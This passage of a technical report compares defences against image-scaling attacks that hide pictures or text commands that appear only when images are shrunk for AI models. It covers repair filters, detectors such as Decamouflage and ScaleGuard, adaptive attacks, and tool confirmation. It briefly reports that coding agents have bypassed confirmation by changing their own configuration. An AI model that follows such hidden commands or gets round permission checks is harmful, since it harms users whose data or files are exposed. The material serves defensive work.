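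This is because a median resists large changes much better than small ones. For example, nine pixels with the values 196 to 204 have a median of 200. To lower the median to 0, an attacker has to set five of the pixels to 0. To raise it to 202, they only have to set the pixels at 200 and 201 to 202, a total change of 3 levels. Raising the average to 202 would take a total change of 18.

Gao and colleagues count a defence as circumvented if an attacker facing it still does better than against the model alone. By this standard, the median filter and all three detectors they tested failed, and only the random filter succeeded. On average, the random filter gives every pixel in the window the same influence, so it behaves like area averaging and leaves the attacker no especially influential pixels to alter. They conclude that developers should use scaling that is robust by design and avoid add-on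 filters, though they acknowledge a new scaling method may require other libraries or even retraining.

This weakness also exists outside the laboratory. The combined attack fooled Tencent's image service in 51.7 per cent of cases, with 3,000 queries per image at a cost of $1.18. The same attack succeeded in 21.8 per cent of cases when it did not exploit scaling.

The finding limits what repairing a pipeline can guarantee about the model's answers, and previews have the same limit, but it doesn't show that the median filter lets hidden pictures through.

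### Comparing an image with its smaller versions

Detection leaves the image unchanged and rejects it if it looks manipulated. It can also reveal that someone is attacking, whereas a safer scaling method blocks the attack without revealing it. A developer checking a collection of training images, for example, may want to know where the altered ones came from.

*Decamouflage* (Kim, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) proposed detection partly because repair filters can degrade images. The median filter's results suggest that it does little damage, but the damage from the random filter is a real problem. The paper's simplest detector shrinks an image, enlarges it to its original size and measures the mean squared difference between the original and the result. The difference is larger for an attack image, such as a sheep that hides a wolf, because the wolf replaces the sheep, whereas a harmless photograph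 only becomes blurred.

On harmless images, the difference averaged 219, or about 15 brightness levels per pixel value. The detector flagged an image as an attack when the difference reached 1,715, or about 41 levels. Decamouflage combined this test with two others by majority vote. One applied a filter that keeps the darkest pixel in each small area, and the other counted bright points in the image's frequency spectrum. Kim and colleagues reported 99.9 per cent accuracy when they set the thresholds using known attack images, and 99.8 per cent when they used only harmless ones. Each test took between 3 and 174 milliseconds on a desktop computer. The researchers discussed adaptive attackers but did not test any.

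In a 2023 evaluation by Quiring and colleagues, the original method of counting bright points did no better than guessing on their photographs, and they point out that ordinary images can have several such points. They also suspect a programming error in Kim and colleagues' earlier comparison of similarity measures, which found the mean squared difference excellent and PSNR useless. PSNR is calculated directly from the mean squared difference, so the two should perform equally well.

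Their own frequency methods detect attacks from the regular spacing of the altered pixels. If a service shrinks images from 1,120 to 224 pixels, an attack on the whole picture creates peaks in the frequency spectrum at multiples of 224 from the centre. The detector can check those positions and ignore peaks that occur naturally elsewhere. Accuracy in the table covers attacks and harmless images together, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

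| Detection method | Whole picture changed | Small area changed |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink, enlarge and compare | 98.5% | 49.7% |
| Strength of the expected peaks | 99.9% | 89.8% |
| Position of the peaks | 100% | 81.0% |
| Repair the pixels and compare small patches | 96.5% | 76.4% |

Checking an image by shrinking and enlarging it fails on small areas for the same reason that similar checks missed the black square in Quiring and Rieck's backdoor test. The check could also miss a line of hidden text.

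The frequency methods were the most accurate until the attacker adapted to them, and then they failed. The pixel comparisons kept working, so Quiring and colleagues recommend using both kinds together. They set each detector to reject about 1 per cent of harmless images. At that rate, a service that receives a million images a day would reject about 10,000 harmless ones, probably far more than the number of real attacks.

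### ScaleGuard

Zhao and colleagues call their detector for hidden text ScaleGuard. It works as follows:

1. It makes one view of the image at 512 pixels and nine smaller ones, at 256, 128 and 64 pixels, each with area, bicubic and Lanczos scaling.
2. It reads the text in all ten views.
3. It rejects the image if text that is absent from the large view appears consistently in the smaller ones.

Zhao and colleagues set the thresholds using 30 attack images and 30 clean ones, then tested ScaleGuard on other images. For the adaptive test, they collected eight attack images that evaded ScaleGuard, trained the image generator on them and made new attacks.

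| | Original attack | After one round of adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Success without ScaleGuard | 43 of 70 (61.4%) | 17 of 40 (42.5%) |
| Success with ScaleGuard | 17 of 70 (24.3%) | 6 of 40 (15.0%) |
| Attack images rejected | 28 of 70 | 11 of 40 |
| Clean images rejected | 0 of 70 | 0 of 40 |

The new images were less successful even without ScaleGuard, and it rejected a smaller share of them, so the fall from 24.3 to 15.0 per cent doesn't mean that it worked better against an adaptive attacker. Before adaptation, it stopped 60 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, and afterwards it stopped 65 per cent. One round of training on eight images is also a mild test, because a determined attacker could continue for many more rounds.

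The success rates depend heavily on how strictly the test defines success. When the model had to recover the hidden text exactly, ScaleGuard reduced the original attack's success rate from 15.7 to 5.7 per cent. The adapted attack's successes fell from seven to three, too few to rule out chance. The results on clean images are encouraging, but the 40 images came from prompts already covered by the 70, so they add little new evidence about false alarms.

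Zhao and colleagues did not measure ScaleGuard's delay. The nine small views together contain about as many pixels as the large one, so reading all ten at their own size might take about twice as much computation as reading the large view alone. If the software enlarges each small view first, it could take closer to ten times as much. ScaleGuard also checks only for text, so it wouldn't detect a sheep turning into a wolf. It also wouldn't detect a command that the model can read at every size.

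### Limiting what a hidden command can do

Trail of Bits considers secure system design the strongest defence, and the confirmation rule it recommends for sensitive tool calls is part of that design. A developer would first remove any tools the task doesn't need, then separate harmless actions from sensitive ones such as sending data or deleting files. Before a sensitive action, the program would stop and show the user what it was about to do, including the recipient and the data.

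This defence works even if nobody knows how the image was resized, and it works equally well when the command comes from a calendar invitation, a PDF's text layer or a website. None of the scaling defences covers as many routes.

Confirmation doesn't prevent false answers, and approval fatigue weakens it. Trail of Bits notes that attacks on coding agents have bypassed confirmation by changing the program's configuration, or exploited lists of permitted websites that were too broad. The permission check therefore has to be somewhere the model's tools can't change it.

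### How the measures compare

| Measure | What it can stop | Who must act | Main cost | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload limit, no resizing | Content that appears only after shrinking | Provider; users with large files | Rejected uploads | Apps that shrink images first; thumbnails |
| One copy for display and model | Hidden differences in scaling, transparency and colour | Provider, then user | Lower resolution on screen | Nobody looks |
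| Area averaging or wide kernels | Pictures hidden in skipped pixels | Whoever runs the resize | Some blur and time; possible retraining | Text in broad shapes |
| Selective median filter | Pictures hidden in skipped pixels | Whoever runs the resize | Time grows with the square of β | Small adversarial changes |
| Selective random filter | Pictures hidden in skipped pixels | Whoever runs the resize | Lower accuracy on ordinary images | Adversarial examples that don't exploit scaling |
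| Older detectors | Most changes to a whole picture | Provider or developer | False alarms | Small changes; adaptive attacks on frequency methods |
| ScaleGuard | About 60% of hidden-text attacks that would have worked | Provider or developer | Ten views per image | Anything other than text; repeated adaptation untested |
| Tool limits and confirmation | Harmful actions, whatever their source | Developer, then user | Interruptions | Habit; false answers; altered settings |
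| Preview | Any hidden picture or text that the user recognises | Provider, then user | Screen space and attention | Habit; tiny text; unattended jobs |
| Documentation | Nothing directly; helps developers test and repair | Provider, then developer | Upkeep | Missing details; outdated pages |

Area averaging is a strong first step because it takes little computation and works on every image without user input. Previews can reveal more kinds of hidden content, including text that survives averaging, but only if someone looks at them carefully. Limits on tool use help in either case because they don't depend on detecting the attack.

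### What the automatic measures need to know

Several of these measures work only if their operator knows the pipeline. Both selective filters need the scaling algorithm and the target size to find the pixels an attacker may have altered. With the wrong size, they would repair some harmless pixels and leave some altered ones.

The shrink-and-enlarge test has the same problem. If the server uses nearest-neighbour scaling but the detector uses area averaging, an altered image of a sheep comes back as a slightly blurred sheep and passes. A frequency detector set for 299 pixels would check for peaks in the wrong places if the server shrinks images to 224. ScaleGuard avoids some of this by trying nine combinations, but it could miss text that appears only at an untested size. If it had the exact image the model receives, it could compare that image directly with the original instead of guessing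 how the server scales it.

A provider has all this information about its own servers and can repair them without telling anybody, but an app developer who sends images to a hosted model usually lacks the information. The developer can still resize each image before upload, ideally with area averaging, using only the published size rule. If that rule is wrong or out of date, the server may resize the image again after the developer's checks.
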